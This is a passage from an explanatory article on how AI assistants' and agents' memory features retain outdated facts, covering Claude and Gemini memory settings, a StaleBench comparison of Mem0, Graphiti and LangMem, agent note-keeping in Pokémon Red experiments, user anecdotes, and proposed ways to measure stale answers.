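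The user has some ways around this. The first time Claude declines to save a sensitive fact, it shows a notice offering to turn the option on, but Claude won't go back and save anything from before the change. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats, and a search might find the accident. But Anthropic describes these searches as prompted by the user, and a request for a commute plan that doesn't mention the injury might not prompt one.

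### Gemini

Google's descriptions of Gemini's memory are not clearly dated, so they may not match the current app. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can enter facts in the settings for Gemini to remember, or ask it to remember something during a chat. In an announcement for users in Canada, Google says that Gemini also remembers "key details and preferences" from past chats, and that this setting is on by default. Users can review and delete their activity in their Google accounts.

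Correcting a single belief in Gemini's memory may have become harder. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, an August 2026 Android Authority article, Grush writes that Gemini used to show a clean list of its memories, but that an activity log has largely replaced it. A log shows what the user said and when, but makes it hard to tell which of two conflicting remarks Gemini now treats as true. It also doesn't show whether Gemini merges such remarks or keeps both.

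### Three memory products for developers

*StaleBench* ran three products that developers add to their own assistants: Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem. Each product processed 329 statements about 150 changing facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Qwen2.5-14B then answered questions using the top five memories each product returned, shown without dates. The same model also decided what the products stored, except in one LangMem row of the table, where GLM-4.6 did.

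All figures are percentages. The last column is for a harder version in which later statements shorten the names, for example to a surname.

| System | Current value ranked first | Old and current values both in top five | Answers right, full names | Answers right, short names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 0.1.118, which can update and delete | 57.3 | 59.3 | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| Mem0 2.0.11, which only adds | 48.0 | 94.7 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
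| Graphiti, default search | 34.7 | 94.7 | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3 | 12.0 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
| LangMem with Qwen2.5-14B | 77.3 | 17.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 41.3 |
| Similarity search over the original statements | 46.0 | 97.3 | 57.3 | 42.7 |

**Graphiti** is the open-source engine behind Zep. When a new fact contradicts an old one, it marks the old one as invalid and keeps it. This step worked well as facts came in, with 157 invalidations for 179 replaced facts. But the default search ignores the marks, and it ranked an invalid fact above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Moving the valid facts to the top of the same results raised correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. Graphiti offers a filter for validity, but developers have to know to turn it on.

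Mem0's newer release no longer decides whether to update or delete existing memories when it stores facts. Release 0.1.118 made 149 updates and 31 deletions and ended with 238 memories. Release 2.0.11 split the same statements into 857 memories and replaced none of them. Yet the older release scored only 9 points higher than the newer one with full names, and 8 points lower with short names.

With Qwen2.5-14B making the decisions, the older release of Mem0 sometimes recorded an update to a memory but left the old text in place. The current fact ranked first for 91.3% of questions when scored from those records, but for 57.3% when scored from the text of the memories. With GLM-4.6, both methods gave 79.3%, because that model did rewrite the text. A developer who counted updates in a log would have greatly overestimated how well the Qwen setup worked.

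*StaleBench* also applied a simple repair to the results Mem0 returned. The repair matched the name in the question to the names in the memories and kept only the newest memory about that person or organization. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 90.0% for the older release and from 62.7% to 99.3% for the newer one. Storing every version of a fact did no harm here, as long as something chose between the versions before the reader answered.

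In this test, the newest statement about a fact was always the current one, so a rule that picks the newest would almost always be right. The 99.3% therefore doesn't estimate Mem0's accuracy in use. When the researchers kept the *oldest* memory instead, the newer release fell to 0.7%. The older release still scored 35.3%, which suggests that its updates had fully replaced the old value for only about a third of the facts.

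The repair would also need changes to work on a personal assistant's memory. Almost every person or organization in the test has only one fact that matters. In an assistant's memory, nearly every note is about the same user, so keeping only the newest note would discard the user's job, diet and home address whenever they mentioned a new hobby. The system would have to match attributes as well as names.

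**LangMem**, from the company LangChain, lets a model insert new memories and rewrite similar old ones. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 83.3%, the best result of the three as installed. It also stored guesses that no statement supported, including that "the user is likely interested in cycling", apparently because some of the statements were about cyclists.

GLM-4.6 is the stronger model, but it made LangMem's memories less useful. It merged separate statements into short biographies, such as a motorcycle racer's teams in order, with the years for each. About a quarter of the top-ranked memories named years after 2020, when the test data ends, so the model had added facts from its own training. With these biographies, the reader rarely gave the outdated answer (3.3%) but often gave one that was neither the outdated nor the expected answer (36.7%). Some of those answers may have been true in the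 real world, so the drop to 61.3% partly reflects how the test defines "current".

These results come from one small reader model and from explicit changes to facts about public figures, which the products are not mainly designed to store. Mem0's standard instructions are to extract facts about the user, and GLM-4.6 followed them so literally that it extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements. Qwen2.5-14B ignored the restriction. The scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a product, but they are better evidence that a product advertised as able to replace old facts can still return them by default.

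### Agents that write their own notes

Agents that work on long tasks often keep notes in files, and those notes go out of date too. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 6, 2026) starts from the problem that Claude must decide what to save before it knows what it will need. Its main remedy, again called dreaming, is for the agent to reread its records between tasks, correct its notes and reorganize them.

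The report's best-known comparison involves the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges as they progress. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news account of the report, gives the figures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps, it had one badge and 413 memory files, many already out of date. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and tested rules, and won four badges.

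Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model and would probably have gone further with any kind of memory, so the comparison can't show that fewer notes make a better player. Isolating the effect of the notes would require running the same model with each set of files.

In one failure from the same experiments, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building, trusted the note, and kept falling into the same trap. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original record of play and corrected it, and it later got through that part of the game. The note was wrong from the start rather than stale, but fixing a stale note would also depend on having an original record to check against.

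More memory did not always help. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, notes that untested guesses and old records interfered with later tasks, and that the benefit of memory varied with the model and its instructions.

### What users notice

Grush describes running a pretend stock portfolio with a chatbot and making clear that it was just for fun. Almost six months later, while planning real investments, Grush asked a related question, and the chatbot reported how much one of the pretend stocks had gained. On another occasion, Gemini brought a fictional country from an old story into an unrelated writing project.

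In both incidents, the assistant kept the content without the context that limited it. Neither memory was stale in the strict sense, because the user never owned the stock and the country never existed. Grush also warns that an assistant may mix a user's old and new religious beliefs, or switch back and forth between two versions of a style guide, but these examples are hypothetical.

*Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a case closer to the cyclist's. Two weeks after Bronsdon gave an agent persistent memory, it reported that a vendor's approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier. Even in this case, it is unclear whether the agent ignored a record of the approval, failed to find it, or never received one. A memory vendor also sponsors the newsletter.

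Such accounts show that people run into these problems, but not how common they are. People write about the strange answers but not the many ordinary ones, and they may never notice a stale answer that sounds reasonable.

### Measuring stale answers in real assistants

Bronsdon quotes a 2026 survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers have concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on "governing, recovering, or relinquishing it".

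Researchers could measure stale answers from outside with test accounts. They would state a fact in one chat, mention the change in another some days later, and wait for any background rewriting to finish. They would then ask a state question, a stale-premise request and a dependent task, each in a fresh chat so that no answer influenced the next. They would also need some accounts with facts that stay true, to catch over-revision, and some with memory turned off, to show how often an assistant passes by luck. Because companies change these features often and offer different versions by plan and region, researchers would need to date every result and record the settings.

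Test accounts alone couldn't show why an answer was stale. To tell whether the failure happened during retrieval or after it, researchers would need the exact text that the answering model received. The LightMem logs include that text, but ChatGPT's list of sources may be incomplete, so OpenAI would have to provide the full record or run the analysis itself.

Researchers could not learn from scripted cases how often assistants give stale answers in ordinary use. To measure that rate, they would need volunteers to confirm which facts about them had changed, and would count only the requests for which a changed fact mattered. If 5% of those requests got a stale answer, the study would need about 1,800 of them to estimate the rate to within one percentage point, and more if many came from the same few people.
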